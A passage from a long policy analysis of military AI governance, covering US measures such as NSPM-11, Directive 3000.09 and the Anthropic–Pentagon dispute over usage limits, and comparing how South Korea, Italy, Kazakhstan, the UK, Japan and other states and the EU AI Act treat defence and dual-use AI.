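The January memorandum does not mention the 2020 ethical principles. Hegseth ordered the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, which could have led to the principles' removal but apparently did not. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles. It listed the January memorandum as the latest in a series of guidance documents. The principles also appear in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 and remain there at least until the department replaces that text.

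In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) went further and claimed that the memorandum had "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum neither uses that phrase nor refers to Directive 3000.09, which contains the requirement. President Trump's order in June to update the directive also implies that it was still in force. The board's power to grant waivers is a better reason for concern.

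The Pentagon has kept its AI principles, but staff do not always follow them. GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. It asked about six "tenets" from a 2021 memorandum that built on the principles. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample is also small, since the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February.

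The office that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions by February, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were "a memo" rather than a department instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and clearer responsibilities but had not carried them out by 22 October.

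### What NSPM-11 forbids and what it drops

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers the Department of War, the intelligence services and other agencies that use national security systems. It rescinds Biden's Memorandum 25 and the accompanying guidance.

NSPM-11 forbids these agencies to develop or use American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must also comply with the Constitution and the laws that protect American citizens' privacy. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

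The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, which already forbids unlawful surveillance. If an intelligence service has legal authority to hold and analyse millions of telephone records, it may still use AI to rank the people in them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's wording on civil liberties as lip service. That is a little harsh, because the memorandum makes named officials responsible for breaches, but it creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

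The framework under Memorandum 25 contained more specific bans, for example on inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone. NSPM-11 has no equivalent, and it does not repeat the duties to assess the risks of high-impact AI before use, to have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and to publish the number of waivers. A service that wants to read people's emotions from video now only has to check whether other law or policy forbids it.

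NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so it also drops the old framework's ban on removing people from the president's nuclear decisions. Other nuclear policies may still require a human decision, so this omission alone does not allow a machine to launch a nuclear weapon.

Some of the lost safeguards could return. The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in these systems. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require safeguards for high-impact AI. The rescission took effect immediately, but the replacement could take until 3 September. Part of the new guidance will be in a classified annex.

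NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the 2020 principle that AI should be governable. NSPM-11 does not require a person to approve the use of force. It criticises America's competitors for showing "little regard for appropriate human oversight" but sets no standard of oversight for American forces.

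Opinions differ on whether these changes loosen the rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance and points to the language on testing and surveillance. Mike Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that he found "a lot more continuity here than change". The answer depends partly on which earlier policy is used for comparison. NSPM-11 is more careful than Hegseth's January memorandum, which treated testing mainly as a possible source of delay, but for the intelligence services it replaced a list of prohibited uses and required safeguards with general principles.

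### The rules for suppliers

NSPM-11 is stricter with AI companies than with the agencies that buy from them. Agencies must ensure that no company is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule concerns what a company could do, so a promise not to interfere would not be enough.

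If an army headquarters uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can cut off access at any time. To comply with the new rules, the army would probably need a copy on its own network or some other guarantee of access. The supplier could still offer updates, but the government would have to approve any that materially changed the model.

The wording is less clear about a model that refuses certain requests because its maker trained it to. If an officer asks such a model to plan a strike and it declines, one could argue that the supplier has prevented the use of the system, or that the army bought a product with limits. Hegseth's January demand for models without usage constraints suggests that the Pentagon would prefer the first, stricter reading, although it concerned companies' policies and did not mention refusals.

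Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default if the contractor has broken the contract, or for convenience without a breach. The requirement extends to subcontractors. On paper, it also applies to a company that helps an agency with unlawful surveillance, because the surveillance ban is one of those policies.

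NSPM-11 allows waivers of up to a year, for instance for an urgent operation, that let an agency keep a supplier whose conduct the administration objects to. The agency head must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Waivers under Memorandum 25 had instead let agencies skip safeguards for people whom AI might harm.

The administration argues in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, that the earlier policy had left American forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The new policy calls for buying models from several companies. Jessica Tillipman, a federal procurement specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that much would depend on the clauses in individual contracts, which she had not yet seen.

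### The update of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December 2026. In July, Just Security was still discussing what a new version should contain. The department might have missed the deadline or issued a new version without making it public, though it published the 2012 and 2023 texts. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

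NSPM-11 gives few clues to what the new version will contain. It requires the new version to respect the chain of command and "operational authorities" and to remain consistent with the memorandum's general policies. These include testing and controllability, but also the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could cite these policies either to keep the senior review of autonomous weapons or to shorten it.

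Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven and its Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. He added that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* links the debate over the directive to the Pentagon's use of AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran.

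Changing what counts as a weapon could matter more than changing the review. The directive currently seems to leave out stand-alone programs that recommend targets. The CSIS analysis proposes treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. A headquarters program that chose targets and passed them to a drone might then need the same senior approval as a drone that chose its own targets. This would make the directive stricter, which would be an odd result of an order to remove barriers.

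### The Anthropic dispute

Civilian codes exclude defence, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own principles, so a supplier's terms of use were one of the few limits it could not change alone. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model that the government allowed on classified networks. In February 2026, according to Breaking Defense, the company raised questions about reports that the armed forces had used Claude to plan attacks on Venezuela and Iran.

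In contract negotiations that month, Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch reports that the company refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and he declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Klare, this essentially barred the company from federal contracts. The government began to switch to other companies' models, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two lawsuits.

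The government's case is that voters choose the president, Congress pays for the armed forces, and both can answer for military decisions in a way that a company cannot. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation with five AI products would have to follow five private codes as well as the law, and could not easily predict how each company would interpret its own terms. Some limits that look reasonable in a contract may also fail in practice. A base under attack by dozens of drones may need software that fires without waiting for a person, and Directive 3000.09 allows defensive systems of this kind without a senior review.

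The government also has a security argument that doesn't depend on who is right about autonomous weapons. A firm that makes artillery shells can't control them after delivery, but an AI company may be able to update its model, restrict it or withdraw access. If the company disagrees with a war, even on principle, troops could lose a tool in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic's case is that it asked for only two limits, and a business can normally decide which services it will sell. It also knows more than its customers about how its model fails, which matters when a failure could kill someone. If the department found the terms unacceptable, it could buy elsewhere, and declaring a supplier a risk goes much further than that. In May the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet.

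The government's reply that the law is sufficient is also weaker than it sounds. Congress has not yet written the human-judgment standard of Directive 3000.09 into general law, and the department had just created a board that could waive requirements of this kind. A ban on unlawful surveillance does not prevent lawful mass surveillance, so a company that believed AI made such surveillance far easier would have good reason to ask for a stricter limit than the law provided.

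The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and many other federal agencies kept using Claude. This weakens the argument that Anthropic was a security risk but does not refute it, since an agency can consider a supplier risky and still need time or a special arrangement to replace it.

The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic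 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both decisions concern what the government may do to a supplier, not whether the Pentagon should use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still use another company's model for both, within the law.

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that the dispute had shaped NSPM-11. Shanahan thought the new policy came too late to affect the pending cases, but that if the administration lost them, the policy might let it cancel Anthropic's contracts again on new grounds. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to work and saw the memorandum mainly as preparation for the next dispute.

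The two limits would have offered only modest protection. A contract term binds only one customer and one supplier, and the people under surveillance cannot enforce it. The company might also have trouble finding out how a classified unit uses its model. Still, without such terms the remaining rules come almost entirely from the government, so the case for "any lawful use" depends heavily on how much the law requires.

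### What Congress might write into law

Congress could change that through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after NSPM-11. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority agreed to include.

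The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement and try to explain what the phrase means. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation, and a fail-safe must let them take manual control. The people in control must also receive enough monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic it uses to select targets.

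For the drone that searches an area for tanks, these requirements would go beyond the current directive in at least one useful way. If it hit a bus, investigators could examine the records to see why the software had classified the bus as a tank. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the drone could apparently still choose its own targets, because an operator would have to be able to intervene but would not have to approve each target.

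The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It seems doubtful that the office could do this, because the department's budget request would cut its funding by two thirds.

Putting the requirements in a statute would protect them from the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive only non-statutory requirements. A defence secretary could not remove them by rewriting a directive either. Congress would still be mainly responsible for enforcement, through hearings and control of the budget, unless the final law gave outsiders a right to sue.

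The authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed in December 2025, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon concerned and the expected duration, according to AGORA. It may have a classified annex, so the public might learn little from it, but members of Congress can see how often the department issues waivers.

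The committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the draft would not. Under the draft, an AI program could therefore recommend which sites to strike, as long as it did not decide to launch.

The protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. If the final law keeps this approach, it will do more about autonomous weapons than about domestic surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused. The committee also supports military AI. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and wants a new command for robotics and autonomous systems.

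The committee's provisions for fiscal year 2027 were still a draft when Liang described them in the summer of 2026. The Senate and House must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and their negotiators may cut or reword any section. Congress usually completes the bill in December.

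## How other states draw the line

South Korea's government cited the EU's AI Act as a precedent when it drafted the rules for its military exclusion. Vietnam, Italy and Brazil have also put exclusions into a law or bill, though they differ on who decides that a system counts as defence. Kazakhstan passed a general AI law with no military exclusion. Britain, Japan, Australia, India and France are closer to the United States, because people inside or close to their defence ministries have published separate principles for military AI.

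### South Korea: officials designate the exempt systems

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act, also called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

Article 4(2) of South Korea's AI Framework Act exempts defence and security AI, within limits that the government sets by presidential decree. English accounts of the article differ on which systems qualify. A summary by National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan refers to AI "developed or used solely" for these purposes, while Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes systems "developed and deployed exclusively" for them. If the army installed a commercial language model on its own servers and used it only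 to summarise intelligence reports, the model would be exempt under the first wording but not the second, because its developer made it for general use. The EU avoided this problem by exempting systems used for defence "with or without modification".

In South Korea, the scope of the exemption depends more on the enforcement decree than on the wording of the act. *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from the science ministry (MSIT), said the draft's second article would specify which tasks count as national defence and national security. According to *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, a joint statement by 15 Korean civil society organisations in December 2025, the draft also let the head of the National Intelligence Service, the defence minister and the commissioner general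 of the police designate exempt AI.

Designation has an advantage over the EU's approach, which leaves a company to judge for itself whether its product is exempt. A Korean contractor could ask whether the defence minister had designated the product. The drawback is that all three officials who can designate products run organisations that use such systems.

The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, objected that the officials could designate AI arbitrarily and too broadly. It wanted narrower exclusions, with the National AI Strategy Committee deliberating on them. That would have involved people from outside the ministry concerned, but the committee is an odd choice for this role. It issued South Korea's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 with the science ministry, and the plan makes an AI-based "defence powerhouse" one of its 12 strategic fields. The commission also thought the committee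 needed more human rights experts. Whichever officials the final decree named, the Act lets the executive decide which AI is excluded.

The police commissioner's role is the most worrying part of the draft. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists as "high-impact" AI the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data "for criminal investigations or arrest operations". Ordinary police facial recognition therefore belongs in the category with the strictest duties. If the commissioner designated a facial recognition system as serving only national security, the Act would no longer apply to it. The decree's list of tasks would limit this power, but the commissioner, who heads the police, would apply the list.

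The Korean exemption removes less protection than the EU's because the Korean Act offers less to begin with. The Act bans no uses of AI, and its duties fall on "AI business operators", a term that covers government agencies only when they do business related to the AI industry. An army that writes a targeting program for its own use probably isn't an operator, so the exemption mainly benefits defence contractors.

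Even a contractor would avoid few obligations by being exempt. Companies that supply high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risks, arrange human oversight, keep records and be able to explain results within technical limits. But the list of high-impact fields does not include weapons or targeting, and the government would have to add them by decree. The highest fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

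Article 27 of the Act provides for "AI Ethics Principles", according to the contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Principles issued under it would presumably also not apply to designated systems, because Article 4(2) takes those systems out of the whole Act. This is despite the Act's definition of AI ethics as standards for all members of society "in all areas" of developing, providing and using AI, which seems to include the army.

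On 27 January 2026, five days after the Act took effect, 33 members of the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence. They argued that the existing Act's defence exclusion left no separate legal basis for regulating the development, operation and safety of defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). Their bill would create a national strategy for developing defence AI and a framework for using it responsibly, but it could easily do more to promote the technology than to regulate it.

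### Italy, Vietnam and Brazil

The EU's AI Act applies directly in Italy, but the Italian parliament added a national AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. It covers subjects such as health care, employment and the courts, and has its own exclusion in Article 6. The EU exclusion depends only on a system's purpose, while Italy's also names the bodies it covers. These are the intelligence services when they act for national security, the armed forces when they act for defence, and the police when they fight certain serious crimes for reasons of national security.

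Italy names the excluded bodies, which makes it harder for others to claim the exclusion. A police force investigating burglaries can't use it, and a private company would presumably have to show that it was working for one of the listed bodies. The excluded bodies must also respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the Italian constitution. They already had to, but a judge hearing a complaint about secret software can now cite a provision on AI.

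Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law exempts AI activities that serve only defence, security or state cryptography. "Security" could have a very broad meaning in Vietnam, because the Ministry of Public Security runs both the ordinary police and the state security service. On a literal reading, a system that the ministry used to find both car thieves and political dissidents would not serve security alone. However, the ministry would make that judgment first, and its decision would probably be final.

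Brazil's Senate approved AI Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve it. The Senate's text excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence and prohibits autonomous weapons.

The bill's exemption for national defence weakens its ban on autonomous weapons. If the army built a drone to find and attack enemy vehicles by itself, the drone would be an autonomous weapon, but the bill would not cover it because it would be used solely for national defence. The ban would still apply to the police, private security firms and criminals. That is useful in a country where police carry out armed raids in cities, but it is much less than a reader would expect from a ban on autonomous weapons.

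### Kazakhstan: a general law with no exclusion

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). None of its 31 articles defines its scope or mentions the armed forces. The Russian text of the bill on the website of the lower house of parliament had no exclusion for them either, so nobody removed one late in the process.

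The law imposes duties on the owners, holders and users of AI systems. On its plain wording, a defence ministry that owned a program for ranking targets would have to manage the program's risks, review them at least once a year, protect the program against failure and intrusion, and keep documentation on it.

A narrow exemption in Article 13 supports this reading. State bodies must give data to a national AI platform and build collections of training data, but the article frees "special state bodies" from both duties. In Kazakh law, these are the security and intelligence services and the state guard. The drafters would not have needed this exemption if they had believed that the whole law left these services out. The armed forces are not special state bodies, so they would apparently have to share their data, which secrecy rules surely prevent. Most likely, the drafters were thinking about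 the economy and gave the army little thought.

Some of the principles would be hard to reconcile with military use. Article 9 requires people who create and operate AI to treat human life as "the highest value", which would be difficult for a company building a loitering munition. But this principle is much vaguer than the Russian code's ban on harmful systems, and a government lawyer could argue that a weapon protects citizens' lives.

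Article 17 sorts AI by how much control people keep over its decisions, and the categories fit military systems surprisingly well:

- **Low autonomy.** The system only recommends, and a person always makes the final choice. A program that ranks targets for an officer belongs here.
- **Medium autonomy.** The system decides, but a person can correct or cancel the decision. This would include a drone that picks its own targets while an operator can call it back.
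- **High autonomy.** Correction by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible", as with a drone that nobody can contact after launch.

The law leaves the rules for highly autonomous systems to other laws. Until parliament passes one, it is unclear whether the army may build a highly autonomous drone freely or not at all. The test for medium autonomy seems to require only that an operator be technically able to cancel an attack, even if they have just two seconds to do so.

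The law mentions defence in its risk classification. A system is high-risk if its "disruption or termination" could seriously harm defence, security, the economy or people's lives, among other things. Because the test concerns what happens when a system stops working, software that runs an air defence network would easily meet it. A targeting program that ran without a fault and led officers to bomb the wrong houses might not, since the harm would come from its operation. Owners also classify their own systems, so a defence ministry would grade its own software.

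The bans in Article 17 of the Kazakh law are the part most relevant to intelligence work. One forbids people to create or operate AI that classifies individuals over time by their social behaviour or predicted characteristics, "except in cases provided for by the laws". A program that ranks residents by how suspicious their telephone records look could well fall under this ban, and an intelligence service would then need another statute that allowed it. The EU's AI Act does not require such a statute. The Kazakh exception is easy to satisfy if an existing intelligence law is broad enough, but it does at least require a law passed by parliament.

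The law is weakest on enforcement. A central government body supervises AI, but Article 30 leaves penalties to other laws. Owners need an audit only if they want their systems on a public list of trusted systems. The law does not expressly allow inspectors to examine military software, and a law on state secrets could prevent them from doing so.

One binding general AI law covers military use by its wording, but the army's critics would struggle to enforce it. New Zealand's voluntary algorithm charter is nearly the opposite case, since it is clear whether it applies to the Defence Force.

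### Defence principles in the United Kingdom and Japan

Britain has no general AI law. Its main civilian document on AI, a March 2023 government white paper, sets five principles, including fairness and transparency, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. None of those regulators oversees how the armed forces fight.

The Ministry of Defence had already published its own policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Its five principles resemble the American ones, but human-centricity has no direct American equivalent. It asks staff to assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over the system's whole life. Those people need not be British or work for the ministry, so civilians near a target would count. The responsibility principle requires staff to define clearly how humans exercise control. The other three require that the relevant people understand a system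 and its outputs, that those in charge act against unexpected bias and harm, and that systems be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The policy also opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. "Context-appropriate" leaves commanders about as much discretion as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Involvement throughout the lifecycle could include designing and testing the weapon, so the phrase does not clearly require anyone to approve an attack.

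In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into a directive for its staff, JSP 936. Each part of the defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks as they go. This answers a common criticism that nobody in particular has to apply ethical principles. But the officers work for the ministry, and the directive gives no right of complaint to a person harmed by a British system.

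Japan's defence guidelines of June 2025 are narrower, covering research and development of defence equipment that uses AI, and they give officials more precise instructions. Japan's civilian guidelines are written for businesses. Its 2025 law on promoting AI treats the technology as important for national security but sets no rules for military use.

Under the defence guidelines, officials first classify a project's risk by how far the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review. Development should not go ahead if the planned equipment could not comply with international humanitarian law or would be a lethal weapon that operates without human involvement. A technical review follows, covering matters such as the operator's responsibility, safeguards against bias and whether others can verify how the system works.

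A British team developing a drone that searches for tanks would assess it against the principles and keep a responsible senior officer informed. A Japanese team would have to resolve the legal question before it started building, when stopping a bad project costs least. But the Japanese guidelines govern development, so they would not specify how closely an officer should watch the drone in battle, and they would have little effect on a program that the armed forces bought ready-made.

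### Australia, India and France

Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government excludes defence by organisation. The policy, which took effect in September 2024, requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. It does not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community, although both may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The exclusion is about as broad as the one in the United States' Executive Order 13960, and it covers the Defence Department's payroll software.

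*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a technical report that Australia's defence science organisation released in 2021, treats military ethics separately. It grew out of a workshop and suggests considering a system under five headings: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Unlike most ethics codes, it includes tools that a project manager could use immediately, such as a checklist and a matrix for recording ethical risks. The report is not official policy, so managers are not required to use these tools.

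In October 2024, India's armed forces received a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, which the country's defence research organisation built around five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. These principles concern the quality of the software and are not specific to military use. They omit human control over the use of force, the main ethical question about autonomous weapons. India's civilian guidelines on AI governance, published in November 2025, are voluntary and mostly concern companies and consumers.

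For civilian AI, France relies on the EU's AI Act, which excludes military uses. For weapons, it has a 2021 opinion from the defence ministry's ethics committee, which rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partially autonomous ones under certain conditions, with a commander setting the limits.

The French position depends on how the committee defined "fully autonomous", a term it reserved for weapons that can change their own rules of operation and make decisions without the command's assessment of the situation. A drone that looks for tanks in an area chosen by a commander would be only partially autonomous, and so potentially acceptable, even though it picks each tank by itself. The same drone would count as autonomous under the American directive. The French position rejects a kind of weapon that few armies would want, although it sounds stricter than the American one.

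### The states compared

The table lists the main civilian document for each state and any separate defence document described above. A state with a dash in the last column may still have separate defence rules.

| State | Civilian document | Year | Binding? | Treatment of defence | Separate public defence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Framework Act | Passed 2024, in force 2026 | Yes | Excludes AI solely for defence or security, as a decree specifies | Bill proposed January 2026 |
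| Italy | Law 132 | 2025 | Yes | Excludes named bodies acting for defence or national security | – |
| Vietnam | AI law | Passed 2025, in force 2026 | Yes | Excludes activities solely for defence, security or cryptography | – |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Senate approval 2024 | Not as a bill | Excludes AI solely for national defence | – |
| Kazakhstan | Law on AI | Passed 2025, in force 2026 | Yes | No exclusion | – |
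| United Kingdom | AI white paper | 2023 | No | Principles for existing regulators | Policy (2022) and directive (2024) |
| Japan | AI guidelines for business | 2024 | No | Addressed to businesses | Development guidelines (2025) |
| Australia | Policy on AI in government | 2024 | Yes, for agencies | Excludes the defence portfolio and intelligence agencies | Technical report (2021), not official policy |
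| India | AI governance guidelines | 2025 | No | Mostly concern companies and consumers | Evaluation framework (2024) |
| France | EU AI Act | 2024 | Yes | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Ethics committee opinion (2021), advisory |

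## Dual-use systems and the word "exclusively"

Most of the exclusions in the table above apply only to AI that serves defence "solely" or "exclusively". The word matters little for missile guidance software or a program that marks school essays, because each has only one kind of user. It matters for systems with both military and civilian users. Russia's code covers only AI used exclusively for civilian purposes, so it leaves these systems out, while the EU exempts only AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its rules still apply to them.

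### Which purposes the word limits

The Russian *AI Ethics Code* covers systems used exclusively for civil purposes, so its wording leaves out dual-use systems. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still covers dual-use systems. Read literally, the Russian code could stop applying to a product after one sale to the army, while the AI Act starts applying to an arms maker's product after one sale to a city's police.

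The Russian sentence has only one verb, "used", and applies to the system as a whole. It does not specify whether copies of a program in two organisations count as one system or two. *Article 2* of the AI Act, by contrast, treats selling a system and using it separately, so the Act can apply to a program's seller while one of its customers is exempt.

Both tests depend on purpose, whereas EU export controls depend on capability. The regulation reproduced in Respectus' *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* defines dual-use items, including software, as those that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". By that definition, a model that detects lorries in aerial photographs is dual-use as soon as someone builds it, but under the AI Act it is a civilian system until someone sells or uses it for defence.

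### The crossing rules in Recital 24

Recital 24 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that move between military and other uses. A military system comes under the Act if anyone uses it, "temporarily or permanently", for another purpose, such as humanitarian work, law enforcement or public security. The new user, not the army or the manufacturer, should then make the system comply if it doesn't already. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the new user has to verify compliance before the use begins.

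A company that offers a system for both exempt and non-exempt purposes from the start must make it comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission's example is a firm that sells remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, for both law enforcement and national security. An intelligence service may still use that product for national security without following the Act's rules for users.

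Conversely, a civilian system that an army uses for defence is exempt from the Act for that use only, whether or not it is modified. The recital imposes no duty at this step, so the army need not tell the manufacturer or a regulator. The Act still applies to the manufacturer's other customers.

Neither the Commission's guidelines nor the recital is binding. Article 2 itself supports most of these results, but it doesn't specify that the new user must ensure the system complies with the Act. The recital's opening sentence omits "exclusively", which could suggest that mixed systems are also exempt, but its later sentence on mixed purposes rules this out. The Commission relies on the recital to explain what "exclusively" means.

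The rule on military systems that are also used for civilian purposes dates back to Slovenia's 2021 compromise text. ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* criticized much of that text, but its redraft kept the sentence stating this rule.

Vogiatzoglou argues in the Verfassungsblog article that a company supplying both civilian and defence customers will have to build at least two versions of its product, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. That seems too strong, since an army may buy the compliant version. But a company that wants to spare its defence customers the cost of compliance has a reason to build them a separate version, because only a system used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes is exempt. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that a version solely for national security would always be profitable, which would limit the practice.

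### From power lines to the border

A company might sell a vision model for inspecting power lines. Drones photograph the lines, and the model marks cracked insulators, sagging cables and people standing too close.

Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and carries the main duties, but how demanding those duties are depends on whether the model is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that detects worn parts as high-risk if neglecting those parts could directly endanger people or property and the grid operator's government has identified it as critical. But the draft excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, because it is only one of several precautions.

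A line-inspection model may or may not count as high-risk. The company's description also matters, because the Digital Omnibus on AI ties a "safety function" to the purpose the provider intends and leaves out tools that only improve efficiency. A company that markets the model as a way to save on helicopter flights may never have to document its training data under the high-risk rules.

The Russian code would cover the same product if the company had signed it. The American rules would not apply to a private power company, since they bind federal agencies.

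If an army buys the model and retrains it on its own drone footage to find vehicles and soldiers, that use is exempt in the EU, but the legal status of the power company's copies does not change. If the supplier did the retraining and delivered the new version only to the army, that version would be exempt too. In the United States, using the model for reconnaissance would make it part of a "national security system", which falls under defence rules instead of civilian ones.

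In Russia the army's copy is plainly outside the code, and the power company's copies may be too, depending on what counts as one system. Clause 4.1 requires signatories to use AI for its intended purpose and in its prescribed field. That would forbid turning an inspection tool into a reconnaissance tool, but the clause applies only to systems within the code's scope, so it gives no protection once the use is military.

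If the army then lends a few drones to the border police for a month to spot people crossing at night, the model falls under the EU's AI Act again, probably with heavier duties than when it inspected power lines. The Commission's draft lists unmanned platforms that flag people for a border-control response as high-risk. A system used only to find people in distress would not be high-risk under this heading, but one used for both purposes would be.

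The border police have to ensure compliance. Because they have changed the model's purpose, they would probably also take on a provider's duties, which the European Commission describes in the draft's general chapter. Arguably, the army should have these duties instead, since the Act's definition of a provider can include a public authority that develops a system and supplies it free of charge. The army also holds the training footage, which the police need for the paperwork.

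A government might answer that guarding the border is national security, an argument that Vogiatzoglou reports civil society groups fear. The argument would be stronger for catching saboteurs from a hostile state than for routine patrols. The Commission counts public security as law enforcement, which the Act covers. Using soldiers for the patrols would not strengthen the government's case, since the purpose would be the same. The Commission also places Frontex, the EU's border agency, within the Act.

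Even so, the police could probably finish their month with the drones without interference, because the postponed duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. For some systems that public authorities already use, the deadline is August 2030. But if the police added live facial recognition to look for suspects, they could breach one of the Act's bans, since the Commission normally treats a forest near the border as publicly accessible, though not the crossing point itself.

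Russia's border guards belong to the FSB, which the code does not exempt by name. But the army also uses the model, so on a strict reading the model is not exclusively civil, and the code does not cover the border guards' use either. If the drones' software counted as a separate system, the code would cover it, but the border service would have agreed to follow the code only if it had joined.

Under the American rules, the result depends on whose system runs the model. The Border Patrol is part of a civilian department, and spotting migrants is not in itself an intelligence or military function. If the Border Patrol ran the model on its own computers, the White House budget office's memorandum for civilian agencies would probably apply. If it watched a feed from the army's system, the model would arguably still be a component of a national security system, and therefore exempt.

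| Step | Russia's code | EU AI Act | Who carries the duty in the EU | US civilian rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
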